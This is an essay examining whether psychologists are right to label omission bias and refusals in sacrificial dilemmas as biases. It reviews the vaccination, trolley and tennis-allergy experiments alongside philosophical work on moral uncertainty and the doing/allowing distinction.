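# Moral Uncertainty and the Labelling of Deontological Intuitions as Biases

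## What makes a moral judgment a bias, and what is a credence-weighted standard?

In the footbridge thought experiment, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander on a footbridge could save them by pushing a large man into its path, which would kill him. Philosophers and psychologists call a case like this, in which harming one person would save several others, a sacrificial dilemma. Suppose a participant in an experiment says she would not push. Whether her answer shows a bias depends on the standard used to judge it. A psychologist who judges answers by the number of lives saved would record a bias, while a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the better outcome, would record a correct answer.

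Psychologists apply the label "bias" to three patterns: people rate harmful acts as worse than equally harmful omissions, prefer options that involve doing nothing, and refuse to harm one person in order to save more. "Omission bias" refers both to rating the act worse and to choosing the more harmful option because it involves no action. A more neutral name, action–inaction asymmetry, leaves open whether the pattern is an error. An inaction preference is a separate tendency to choose not to act, whether or not acting would wrong anybody.

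### A bias needs a standard

The word "bias" comes from lawn bowls. In an excerpt from his book in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly explains that makers weighted one side of each ball, usually with lead, so that it ran in a curve. Recognizing the curve requires knowing what a straight path would be. Similarly, calling a moral judgment biased requires a standard to compare it with, and people disagree about what that standard is.

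In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, the psychologists Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) wrote pairs of cases in which a harmful act and a harmful omission had the same intention, knowledge and outcome. They explicitly assumed that no moral difference remained between the two, so they counted anyone who still judged the act worse as showing omission bias. They defined bias as "a way of thinking that prevents us from achieving our goals ...".

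That definition seems to appeal to the person's own goals. If so, it does not obviously apply to the participant on the footbridge, who may have the goal of never killing anyone and achieves it by refusing to push. Spranca and colleagues add, however, that a person can be biased without acknowledging it, even after reflection. People can certainly be wrong about what serves their own goals, but this addition means that her refusal could still count as a bias even if she endorsed it after careful thought. Calling it a bias depends on the premise that the act and the omission are morally equivalent.

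They knew that some philosophers reject the premise, but replied that the case for treating acts as worse than omissions ultimately rests on intuitions about examples. They gave two reasons to distrust those intuitions. First, many of the examples differ in more than whether someone acts or fails to act. For instance, we may rightly refuse to shoot one prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten because giving in would set a precedent. Second, philosophers have psychological biases like everyone else. The first reason is fair and calls for better examples. The second proves less than it seems to, because the conviction that only outcomes matter also relies on intuition at some point.

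Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) contains the most developed general account. Kishore (2024), in a review of *Bias*, quotes its central claim that bias typically involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". A review in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the systematic element with a criminal court, which aims to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that occasionally fails because of poor evidence has made mistakes without being biased. If the judge believes that defendants of one race are probably guilty, the failures run in one direction and the court is biased. The norm must also be genuine, which Kishore contrasts with merely conventional or statistical norms. A survey showing that most people would refuse to push, or that most would push, therefore cannot establish which group is biased.

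Whether favouring one's own child is a bias depends on which norm applies, as an example from the Public Discourse reviewer shows. A mother at a public pool can save either her own drowning daughter or a stranger's son. She judges that the boy has the better prospects, suppresses what she regards as her bias, and saves him. Most of us would find her callous, because parents are expected to favour their own children. If she were the lifeguard, employed to protect every swimmer equally, we would think the same choice tragic but proper, because favouring her daughter would depart from the norm for lifeguards.

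So people who disagree about which norms are genuine will disagree about who is biased. Kelly (2024), in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, uses this to explain why an accusation of bias so often draws the same accusation in return. In the footbridge case, one side can say that people who refuse to push are swayed by squeamishness, and the other can say that people who would push fail to see what we owe the man on the bridge. Neither charge is irrational from the accuser's point of view, but neither can persuade the other side until someone has argued for the norm behind it.

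Kelly's account has trouble with some examples. Johnson (2024) observes in *Varieties of Bias* that a person who consistently mispronounces "Gödel" departs systematically from a norm, but we would not call her biased. A review of *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* adds the example of a referee who misapplies one foul rule in the same way to both teams, and so is incompetent but favours nobody. Kelly replies that he is sharpening a useful concept and never promised to match every ordinary use of the word. The objection still has some force for moral psychology, because a participant who misapplies a principle in a patterned way might be more like that referee than like a bigoted judge.

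Johnson also sets out a rival view, which she and the philosopher Louise Antony have defended, that a bias is whatever leads a thinker from incomplete evidence to one of several conclusions that fit it equally well. Human vision, for example, relies on the assumption that light comes from above, and we would see much worse without it. Kelly, in *In Defense of Bias*, answers that many standard cases of bias do not involve incomplete evidence of this kind. He accepts that the word has a non-pejorative sense, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, disputes this. The neutral sense is of little use in the footbridge case, because a deontologist could admit to a bias that implied no error, and the psychologists' label would no longer be a criticism. The workable definition for moral judgment is a systematic departure from an explicitly stated standard of correct judgment.

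### Four kinds of error

Someone who calls the refusal to push an error may have any of four complaints in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

The simplest criticism of the judgment is that it is false, because pushing was right and the participant denied it. To show this, the critic needs to know the true ethical theory, or at least enough of it to settle the case.

A critic may instead mean that the judgment is unreasonable given the evidence and arguments the person had. A judgment can be false but reasonable, or true but unreasonable. As the Notre Dame review points out, people who once believed that the sun goes round the earth were wrong, but they fitted their beliefs to their evidence and were not biased. Kelly imagines a man who believes, with no evidence, that pit bulls are dangerous, in a world where they are. In ethics, someone who reads both sides carefully and accepts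 deontology may be mistaken about the footbridge case without being unreasonable. Someone else may approve of pushing only because he dislikes large men, and be right by luck.

A moral judgment may also be called a bias because it conflicts with the person's other judgments. Suppose the participant also believes that only the number of survivors determines whether an act is right. She cannot consistently keep both that principle and her refusal. The critic can show this without relying on an ethical theory, which makes this the easiest charge to prove. But the charge is limited, because she can drop the principle and keep the refusal. Appeals to "treating like cases alike" often have this form, and the Notre Dame review notes that the requirement covers only cases that are alike in relevant respects. The two sides disagree about whether an act and an omission are alike in those respects.

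Finally, the critic may object that a morally irrelevant factor produced the judgment. The order in which a participant reads two cases is clearly such a factor, but bodily movement is a harder case. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, on whom Spranca and colleagues rely, looked for what separates acts from omissions and found differences such as the number of movements that would bring about the outcome. If John wants Ivan to eat something that will make Ivan ill, John has few ways of getting him to eat it and many ways of failing to stop him. Bennett thought the number of ways was morally irrelevant. A deontologist can agree and still hold that there is more to the distinction between acts and omissions. Even a judgment produced by an irrelevant factor may still be correct. In an example from Public Discourse, a pollster who interviews a thousand people in one small city has used a poor method,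 but the poll is accurate if the city happens to mirror the country.

Doubt about which ethical theory is true affects these complaints to very different degrees. It weakens the charge of falsehood, because the critic can no longer assume that their own theory is true. It barely affects the charge of inconsistency. Its effect on the charge of unreasonableness depends on how likely each theory is. The charge of irrelevant origin still holds only for factors that are morally irrelevant on every plausible theory. Whether the three patterns are biases therefore depends on which complaint the critic is making.

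### What the two sides disagree about

In consequentialist theories, only outcomes determine what is right. The best known of these theories is utilitarianism, which measures outcomes by well-being. If a doctor has enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each, a consequentialist would say the doctor should give it to the five, other things being equal.

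Deontologists would mostly agree with that. They disagree with consequentialists when saving the five requires wronging someone. A sheriff can prevent a riot that would kill five people by having an innocent man hanged for a crime. A deontologist thinks the hanging is wrong even if it prevents the riot and nobody ever finds out. A consequentialist who opposes it has to point to other bad effects, such as damage to public trust in the courts.

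A constraint is a deontological prohibition on doing something to someone that can hold even when breaking it would do more good. In the standard example, a surgeon could kill one healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Some deontologists treat the constraint against killing as absolute. Moderate deontologists give it finite weight and think it yields when enough is at stake. A moderate might forbid the surgeon to kill to save five lives but permit a killing that saves a million. The number of lives at which the constraint yields is its constraint weight. Deontologists disagree widely about that number, and many decline to name one.

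The doing/allowing distinction is the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing equal harm to happen. On this view, it is harder to justify a doctor's giving a dying patient a lethal drug than the doctor's ordering, with the same intention, that nobody resuscitate him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists believe that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all anti-consequentialists disagree. So when Spranca and colleagues assumed that the two are equivalent if intention and outcome are the same, they took one side in a dispute between the main families of ethical theory.

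A further distinction is between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. In a variant of the footbridge case, a bystander can pull a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. The worker's death is a side effect, since the five would be saved even if he were not there. On the footbridge, pushing the man saves the five only because his body stops the trolley. Many deontologists permit pulling the switch and forbid the push for this reason. The doing/allowing distinction cannot explain the difference, because the bystander does harm in both cases.

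### Credence and the mixed standard

Few people are certain which of these views is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know every relevant fact about the nets and still not know whether she is obliged to buy them, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

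MacAskill and colleagues represent moral uncertainty with credences. A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a theory's being true, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). People can also have credences in single claims. One of MacAskill and colleagues' own examples is the claim that killing is equivalent to letting die, which is very nearly the assumption behind the term "omission bias". They do not require the numbers to be precise, and they leave open whether the credences that count are those a person actually has or those she ought to have on her evidence. This matters for a charge of bias because, if her actual credences counted, a person could clear herself by being very confident in whatever theory suits her.

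A credence-weighted standard, or mixed standard, combines the verdicts of several moral theories. It takes how strongly each theory favours an option (the option's choiceworthiness), weights this by one's credence in the theory, and adds up the results. MacAskill and Ord argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness* that both the probabilities of the theories and the stakes on each should count. One rival, which they name My Favorite Theory, is to follow whichever theory one finds most likely. Under that rule, someone with a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in deontology would push the man off the bridge, and the 0.4 would have no effect. If stakes count too, deontology can prevail, provided that the killing is a grave enough wrong on deontology compared with the loss of four extra lives on consequentialism. Such comparisons between theories are difficult, and the Stanford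 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute constraints among the things that expected-value reasoning struggles to accommodate.

The option this method ranks highest may still be wrong. MacAskill and colleagues use "appropriate" for what a rational and morally conscientious person with given beliefs would prefer, and they distinguish this from what is correct on the true theory. If every theory a person takes seriously forbids an option, choosing it is inappropriate even if the true theory, which she never considered, recommends it.

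A critic can use a mixed standard in two ways. The first is to compute a single combined verdict and check people's judgments against it. If the combined verdict is not to push, people who refuse to push meet the standard, and a systematic tendency to push would be the bias. A judgment that departs from the standard is unreasonable given the credences, but not necessarily false.

The other use is to report the probability that a judgment is an error. With the credences above, and assuming that five lives do not outweigh the constraint, the judgment that one should not push has a 0.6 probability of being false. Refusing can still be the appropriate choice under the combined verdict, so this probability is not a verdict on the person who refuses. A driver may likewise sensibly slow down for a blind corner that is probably clear. Someone who used these probabilities to always pick the option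 most likely to be right would be following what MacAskill and Ord call My Favorite Option, another of the rivals they argue against.

Calling deontological intuitions biases raises two questions. The first is whether the three patterns (judging acts more harshly than omissions, preferring inaction, and refusing to sacrifice one person for several) are still errors once deontology is given non-negligible credence. The second is whether, if a mixed standard implies they are not errors, someone who adopts it can still call any moral judgment a bias, since there may always be a theory with a little credence that justifies the judgment.

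## What did the studies of omission bias and sacrificial dilemmas find, and what did they assume?

Spranca and colleagues tested their matched pairs of acts and omissions in six experiments, mostly with students at the University of Pennsylvania. They paid participants by the hour and asked for written reasons because they wanted considered judgments rather than first reactions. They placed the stories next to each other so participants could see that the intentions matched.

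### Tennis, trains and brain damage

In the first experiment, 57 students read about John, an amateur who has reached the final of a club tennis tournament against the professional Ivan Lendl. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house dressing contains it. At dinner the night before the match, John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while Ivan orders it. The students rated John's morality in each ending from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100. Thirty-seven students rated each omission less bad than either of the matching acts, and only one rated an omission worse.

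In another story, Ellen witnesses a car accident and wants to protect the driver who caused it. She either tells the police that the innocent driver was at fault or tells them nothing. Of the 57 students, 39 rated her silence less bad than her lie, and nobody rated it worse. Among the students who distinguished acts from omissions, the average gap was 27.6 points, with individual gaps ranging from 1 to 70.

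Of the 26 students who rated John's acts worse than his omissions and answered the questions about causation clearly, 22 said that he did more to cause the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified the difference in their ratings. One wrote that John, by keeping quiet, does not plant the seed but "just lets it grow".

An act can also seem worse because it suggests a stronger intention to harm, which Spranca and colleagues accept as a good reason for judging it more harshly. They tried to remove that reason in their second experiment, in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself, so John says nothing. Of 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same whether he spoke or not. Ten of those 33 still thought speaking was more immoral, and none thought silence was. In a similar version of Ellen's story, five out of 33 thought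 acting was more immoral.

The proportion who judged John's act more harshly dropped from about two-thirds to under a third. The researchers had also changed the question and left out the outcome, so the drop has several possible causes. One is that some students in the first experiment had assumed a difference in intention without mentioning it. The second experiment gives better evidence that some people think the difference between acts and omissions matters in itself, but it suggests they are a minority.

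The third experiment used a runaway train. Sam, a mechanic alone in a train yard, can leave the train on its track or switch it to another, and men are working at the bottom of both. The four endings vary whether he switches the train and whether two or three men end up at risk. Of the 32 people who gave usable rankings, 21 ranked leaving the train heading for three men above switching it towards three, and nobody ranked them the other way round.

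If people simply react more strongly to actions, good or bad, they should also give Sam extra credit for switching the train away from three men and towards two. Ten participants did rank that switch above leaving alone a train already heading for two. Nine ranked it below, and they marked Sam down for acting whether the outcome was good or bad. Four of these nine gave the difference between acting and not acting at least as much weight as an extra man at risk.

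In the fourth experiment, participants imagined making the decision themselves, so they didn't have to guess anyone else's intentions. A patient has an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would remove that risk but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. In a second set of cases, the researchers swapped the two percentages. Forty-eight people rated both options from −100 to 100, first as a physician, then as the patient and then as a public health official. Half of them took the cases in reverse order.

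On average, participants rated inaction 16 points higher than treatment, but risk mattered much more to them. As physicians, they gave treatment an average of 53 when it was the safer option and −52 when it was the more dangerous one. In 13% of comparisons, participants preferred doing nothing even though it was more dangerous, while in only 2% they preferred the more dangerous treatment. So a few people will occasionally accept a greater risk of harm to avoid acting.

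The gap was 14 points when participants imagined that they were the patient. A person who accepts a treatment for herself wrongs nobody, so a moral rule against harming others cannot explain this gap. Spranca and colleagues say that acting and not acting are clearly equivalent in self-interested decisions, since every existing theory of rational choice ranks options by their expected consequences. This is much easier to accept than the claim that acting and not acting are morally equivalent, and a deontologist could agree with it.

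The last two experiments examined which features of omissions people care about. In one story, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. He either leaves alone an antenna that already points the wrong way, or stands in front of a working antenna and fails to move. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 participants thought standing in the way was worse. If the soldier had been somewhere else, the message would have got through with the working antenna but not with the misdirected one. Participants also gave weight to bodily movement and to whether something else was already causing the harm.

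### The vaccination studies

Vaccination is a practical choice with a similar structure, because a vaccine may kill a few children while preventing a disease that kills more. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it completely but can have fatal side effects. They asked the students for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory.

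Someone who only wanted to minimise deaths would accept up to 9 deaths from the vaccine per 10,000. Only 9% of the students went that high, while 57% gave figures between 1 and 8 and 23% would accept none.

In a variant, the vaccine killed only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. The number of deaths at each level of risk stayed the same, but 47% of the students accepted the maximum risk. The government acts in both versions, so a simple dislike of action cannot explain the change. The students were objecting to a vaccine that kills children who would otherwise have lived.

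The variant also gives a reason to distrust the measure. No child could be made worse off by this vaccination programme, yet about half the students still did not accept the maximum risk. Some of the low answers in the original version must therefore have come from something other than a distinction between killing and letting die, such as dislike of compulsory vaccination or a habit of avoiding the end of a scale.

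In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron analysed 24 students' answers to eight versions of the problem. For their own child, the students accepted an average of about 5.5 deaths in 10,000 from the vaccine when the flu killed 10 in 10,000. Their answers about a law requiring vaccination were much the same. When vaccinated children died only because the vaccine had failed to protect them from the flu, the average rose to 7.1.

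The average fell to 4.4 when the students learned that all the deaths from the vaccine would occur in a group of 100 susceptible children in every 10,000. No test could identify those children, and the overall risk had not changed. When the researchers said that susceptibility depended on the level of a chemical in the body, the average fell further, to 3.2. In two more experiments, people were also less willing to vaccinate when they knew of such a group. In one of these, with 30 students, a group susceptible to the flu rather than to the vaccine had no consistent effect on their choices.

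The most dramatic figures come from the fourth experiment, in which 40 students wrote down how many children out of 100,000 would have to die of the flu before they would vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 10, the average answer was 2,584, which Ritov and Baron call "an immense omission bias". However, an average of 40 open-ended answers is very sensitive to extreme ones. A single student who wrote 100,000, perhaps meaning that she would never vaccinate, would have added 2,500 to the average.

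Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that nobody had convincingly shown a general reluctance to vaccinate, or shown that such a reluctance, if it existed, was a bias. Their own questionnaire balanced the risks of the disease and the vaccine, and a clear majority of both the 103 undergraduates and the 192 other adults chose to vaccinate. Two further experiments found problems in the earlier measures that could have made most people appear to oppose vaccination.

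Participants' intentions also depended on how much regret they expected to feel if things went badly, which led some to favour the vaccine and others to oppose it. Few mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choices.

The evidence that a majority favours vaccination is less damaging to Ritov and Baron than it looks, because they never claimed that everyone is reluctant. They wrote that most of their participants showed no bias, but that a substantial minority could still affect a vaccination programme. This is a little hard to reconcile with their first experiment, in which 80% of the students set the acceptable risk below 9 in 10,000. If only a minority were biased, that measure overstated the reluctance, much as Connolly and Reb suspected.

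Ritov and Baron had also anticipated the appeal to regret. They regard choosing so as to avoid regret as a kind of selfishness, because the person who decides feels the regret and the people who die do not. This is a moral criticism, and it applies to a parent who puts her own peace of mind before her child's safety, but not to one who expects regret because she believes she would have done something wrong.

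A year later, Baron and Ritov replied to their critics in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, which also reported new data. They define omission bias as a preference for harm caused by omissions over equal or lesser harm caused by acts. A deontologist could accept that definition, because it describes what people prefer and leaves open whether they are wrong. For the same reason, the definition cannot be used to answer Connolly and Reb's second objection.

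The role people imagine themselves in may also affect their choices. In an online study reported by Scientific American, 2,400 people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5% chance. Those playing a parent, a doctor or a medical director were all more likely to choose the vaccine than those deciding for themselves. Spranca and colleagues had found no significant difference between such roles, but had only 48 participants.

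### Does the asymmetry hold up elsewhere?

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans recruited online. They showed each participant only one ending of each story, because some critics suspected that the asymmetry appeared only when people compared acts and omissions side by side. They measured the asymmetry with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

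Participants who read about an act gave higher immorality ratings than those who read about an omission. The average ratings differed by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.45 for John and 0.47 for Ellen). Participants also awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an act.

This is good evidence that side-by-side comparison did not create the asymmetry. But participants who saw an act also thought the person had intended the harm more. For Ellen's story, the difference in perceived intention (0.58) was larger than the difference in immorality. Spranca and colleagues had used side-by-side stories to prevent such differences. Without that control, the replication cannot show how much of the asymmetry would remain among people who thought the intentions were equal.

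People also judge omissions less wrong than actions for offences other than injuries and lies. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, wrote pairs of stories about twelve offences, including theft, cheating, littering, flag-burning and cannibalism. In one pair, a man either pays a masseuse for sex or gives her an ordinary tip and does not stop her when she begins. The 151 undergraduates judged the omission less wrong for eleven of the offences, and the difference for the twelfth, marijuana use, fell just short of significance.

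The size of the effect depended on the order of the stories. Students who read the omissions first judged them less wrong than the acts for all twelve offences. Among those who read the acts first, the difference disappeared for four offences, including euthanasia. Neither group judged omissions worse than acts for any offence. So the direction of the asymmetry is fairly stable across subjects and methods, but its size varies a good deal with how the researcher asks the question.

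### Trolleys

In sacrificial dilemmas, most people accept switching the trolley onto the side track, and most condemn pushing the man off the footbridge. Later experiments have tried to separate the possible reasons for the contrast, such as the use of physical force.

People's judgments seem to depend partly on whether the death is a means or a side effect. DeScioli and colleagues describe an experiment by John Mikhail in which the side track loops back to the main one, so that diverting the trolley saves the five only if something heavy on the loop slows it down. When the heavy thing was a man, 52% of participants judged the diversion impermissible, compared with 38% when it was an object with a man standing in front of it. The man dies in both versions, and a consequentialist has no reason to distinguish between them.

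Even people's responses to the ordinary switch case fit consequentialism less well than they seem to. Researchers usually ask whether switching is acceptable, but a standard utilitarian would say it is required. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, randomly assigned 100 Americans to one question or the other. Of those asked whether switching was acceptable, 70% said yes, compared with only 36% of those asked whether it was required.

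Sheskin and Baumard conclude that people think switching is allowed but not required. But each participant answered only one question, so nobody expressed both views. If the two groups were alike, and if everyone who thinks switching is required also thinks it acceptable, then about 36% regard it as a duty, 34% as optional and 30% as wrong. These are rough figures from small groups, but they suggest a three-way split rather than a shared view that switching is optional.

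Sheskin and Baumard ran a second study to check whether participants denied that anything is morally required. In a version where the side track was empty, 92% said that switching was required, so nearly all the participants believed in a duty to save lives. Many thought that the duty lapsed when fulfilling it would kill somebody.

Their third study put one worker on each track. A utilitarian would normally be indifferent between one death and another, but only 28% of participants thought it acceptable to switch. The fourth study tested whether people simply dislike interfering when it achieves nothing, by replacing the workers with paintings. 60% of participants accepted that switch, compared with 22% when human lives were at stake. A general dislike of interfering might explain some of the reluctance to swap one life for another, but not most of it.

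The fifth study reversed the numbers, so that the trolley was heading for one worker and John could send it towards five. 82% said that sending it towards the five was not acceptable. In the original case, most participants had denied that John had to switch, which implied that he could permissibly let five people die. Participants' answers therefore depended on how five people came to die, much as in the train yard.

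### Why the researchers called the pattern an error

These numbers show a mistake only if the act and the omission in each story are morally equivalent, as Spranca and colleagues assume. Besides Bennett, they cite the philosophers Peter Singer and R. M. Hare, who rejected the distinction on utilitarian grounds.

Singer and Hare derive their rejection of the distinction between acts and omissions from utilitarianism, so their arguments can do little to persuade someone who doubts utilitarianism. Bennett's argument doesn't assume utilitarianism, but it may miss what people care about. He focused on the number of ways of bringing about a harm, and hardly any of the 20 participants in the sixth experiment thought that this mattered by itself. They cared much more about whether the harm had another cause, and whether it would have happened without the person.

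Spranca and colleagues answer that this kind of causation is irrelevant as well. John was at the table and knew about the allergy, so they think it makes no difference what would have happened if he had been somewhere else. In their view, it matters only whether another choice open to him would have led to a different outcome. A deontologist would reply that this is the point in dispute, because John could have prevented the stomach ache in both endings but brought it about in only one.

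Spranca and colleagues distrust the appeals to intuition made by the philosophers Frances Kamm, Shelly Kagan and Bonnie Steinbock. Ritov and Baron go further and say that appealing to intuition begs the question, since the correctness of the intuition is what is at issue. This objection is fair against anyone who defends the distinction between acts and omissions merely by repeating that killing seems worse than letting die. But a researcher also begs the question by assuming that acts and omissions are equivalent and then counting everyone who disagrees as biased.

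Jonathan Baron, who worked on both sets of studies, has a better argument than the bare premise. He thinks that people overgeneralise a useful rule. In ordinary life, someone who does harm usually knows more about it, intends it more and makes more effort than someone who lets it happen, so it makes sense to learn that doing harm is worse. In his view, people go wrong when they apply this rule to a case in which knowledge, intention and effort are all the same. Spranca and colleagues compare them to a student who learns that the area of a parallelogram is its base times height, and then uses the formula on a trapezoid.

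This is a plausible account of how people come to have the intuition. It also explains why harmful omissions seem less bad to people than harmful acts, even in stories that stipulate equal intentions. Sheskin and Baumard report that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued along the same lines. His example is people who would rather have a car with no airbag than one whose airbag saves many lives and accidentally kills a few. He thinks they are applying a sound rule against betrayal to a case where it leads to absurd results.

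But the comparison with geometry has a weakness. We can prove that base times height gives the wrong area for a trapezoid, and the student will accept the proof. To show that someone has taken a moral rule too far, we need to know what the rule is for. If its purpose is to pick out people with bad intentions, it has no use when the intentions are equal. If it also expresses a duty not to kill that is stricter than the duty to save, it still applies. We cannot determine which account of the rule is right from evidence about where people learned it.

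Ritov and Baron also make an argument that depends much less on a general theory. Suppose you must choose between killing five people and letting ten die, all drawn at random from the same population. Every member is twice as likely to die from your omission as from your act, so every member would prefer you to act. If you refuse, you go against the wishes of everyone the choice puts at risk.

This argument is strong for vaccination. A child who faces a risk of 10 in 10,000 from the flu and 5 in 10,000 from the vaccine is safer with the vaccine. The argument is much weaker in the footbridge case, because the large man knows that he is the one who would die and has no reason to want anyone to push him. Someone could therefore accept Ritov and Baron's reasoning about vaccines and still think that pushing him is wrong.

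Baron restated the charge of error in a blog post, *Moral rules* (2011), a response to an article by Bennis, Medin and Bartels on moral rules and calculation. He explains that the demonstrations of omission bias claim that participants are making an error, in particular because judgments like theirs would lead to more harm. Such judgments often do lead to more harm. If a parent refuses a vaccine that is safer than the disease, her child is more likely to die. But it is a further question whether accepting more harm is always a moral error.

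Psychologists' experiments cannot settle which morality is right, since recruiting more participants would not tell us whether acts really are worse than omissions. But it is a little unfair to object that Baron and his colleagues had no authority to settle the question, because they argued for their standard, as anyone may, and never claimed to derive it from data.

Spranca and colleagues concede that "omission bias is not necessarily an error", because people might do better overall by always respecting the distinction between acts and omissions than by trying to work out the ideal answer each time. This is a limited concession to deontology, since they still judge the rule by how well it works, and they think it unlikely that people would do better with it. A deontologist who believes that killing is worse than letting die does not need to show that the belief is useful.

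### Keeping the data and dropping the premise

Most of the measurements still hold if we set the premise aside. For example, 37 of 57 students judged John's silence less harshly than his recommendation, and in 19 of 144 comparisons respondents favoured a more dangerous inaction. DeScioli and colleagues call the pattern an "omission effect" rather than a bias, which does not weaken their results. Sheskin and Baumard likewise object to treating utilitarianism as the standard and every departure from it as a bias, and they can report all five of their studies without doing so.

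Some of the researchers' descriptions have to change. Ritov and Baron write of students who decided not to vaccinate "at the optimal level", where "optimal" means the fewest deaths. Spranca and colleagues call a preference for the more dangerous inaction an anomaly, which assumes that people should always choose the lower risk. That assumption is reasonable for a patient choosing for herself, but it is more questionable for a physician, because someone might think that a doctor has a stricter duty not to cause brain damage than to prevent it.

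Baron's theory of overgeneralisation combines a psychological claim with a moral one. The psychological claim is that people learn a rule from ordinary cases and apply it to unusual ones, which researchers could test without taking any view about ethics. The moral claim, implied by the word "overgeneralise", is that the rule does not belong in the new cases. Spranca and colleagues also suggest that the distinction between acts and omissions is self-serving, because it lets comfortable people feel innocent while they neglect those they could easily help. This could be tested too, for instance by checking whether people endorse the distinction more readily when it excuses them, but none of the six experiments did so.

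A few of the judgments recorded in these studies look like mistakes even without the premise. The students in Ritov and Baron's study became less willing to vaccinate when they learned that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, although nobody could identify those children and the overall risk was the same. A parent who holds that killing is worse than letting die has a reason to demand a safer vaccine whether or not she knows about the vulnerable group.

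## Which of these judgments would a deontologist actually endorse?

Someone with a credence of 0.4 in deontology has a reason to take its verdicts seriously, but this gives her reason to respect a non-utilitarian intuition only if some deontological theory supports it. For example, a person who always prefers the left-hand track in trolley cases will sometimes choose the outcome with more deaths, and no deontologist would defend that preference.

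Deontologists disagree among themselves, but their theories have a good deal in common. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar lists what he and other deontologists typically believe. People have rights against harm and rights to aid, and the duty not to harm them is more demanding than the duty to aid them. We owe special care to our family and friends. It matters how someone causes a harm, and her intentions can matter too. Lazar admits that not all deontologists share these commitments and that plenty of consequentialists would accept some of them. Nothing on his list implies that doing nothing is in itself better than doing something.

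### Why doing harm might be worse than allowing it

Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, argues that we must know how doing harm differs from allowing it before we can tell whether the difference matters. Philippa Foot drew the distinction by looking at the sequence of events that leads to a harm. On her account, someone does harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to stop it.

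Foot's distinction between doing harm and allowing it differs from the distinction between moving and keeping still. In her example, an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing someone else to spoil it. Conversely, a donor can let a child starve by phoning her attorney to cancel a payment. So even someone who firmly accepts Foot's distinction has no general reason to prefer inaction.

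Foot thought the distinction mattered because it usually takes more to justify overriding a negative right, which protects us from interference, than a positive right, which entitles us to help.

Warren Quinn tries to explain why negative rights should be stronger than positive ones. He imagines a man trapped on a road, and rescuers who can save five other people only by driving over him. If they may kill him whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose, he has no real say over what happens to his body. Quinn concludes that the man's body would then belong to the community. For it to be his own, his refusal must sometimes outweigh the greater needs of others.

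Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument does not single out negative rights. We could also give people some say by favouring rights over the upper half of the body, which would be absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard tries to fill this gap with her own theory. She argues that something belongs to us only if we are protected from two kinds of imposition. Other people must not damage it for their own ends or be entitled to demand that we use it for theirs. A constraint against doing harm gives us the first protection, and a permission to allow harm gives us the second.

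The review *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) objects that Woollard's analysis seems unable to account for some clear cases of doing harm. If so, she has drawn the line between doing and allowing harm in slightly the wrong place. That would weaken her theory, but ownership of our bodies could still require such a line.

### Bennett's and Kagan's objections

Spranca and colleagues relied on the analysis of Jonathan Bennett, who thinks someone is responsible for a harm in the positive way, roughly by doing it, if most of the things she could have done would not have led to it. Since the number of options seems morally unimportant, most readers conclude that doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it. Bennett says we think otherwise because the harms we do are usually easy to avoid, while preventing harm often takes some effort.

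The standard reply is that Bennett has analysed the wrong distinction. Quinn imagines that if Henry moves at all, he will set off a motion detector and cause an explosion that kills Bill. Almost everything Henry could do would lead to Bill's death, so on Bennett's account, if Henry waves his arm, he merely allows Bill to die. Most of us would say that Henry kills him. In a case of Howard-Snyder's, an assassin shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to fire if the first hesitates. Most of what the first assassin could have done would also have ended in the victim's death, yet he plainly kills the victim.

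Bennett answers that movement misleads us, because we rarely face cases where keeping still is almost the only way to bring something about. He describes a person who finds himself sitting on someone's chest and suffocates her by not getting up. The example shows that we can do harm by keeping still, but it doesn't help him with the assassin. If his analysis misclassifies such a clear killing, we learn little about whether killing is worse than letting die by showing that the number of options doesn't matter.

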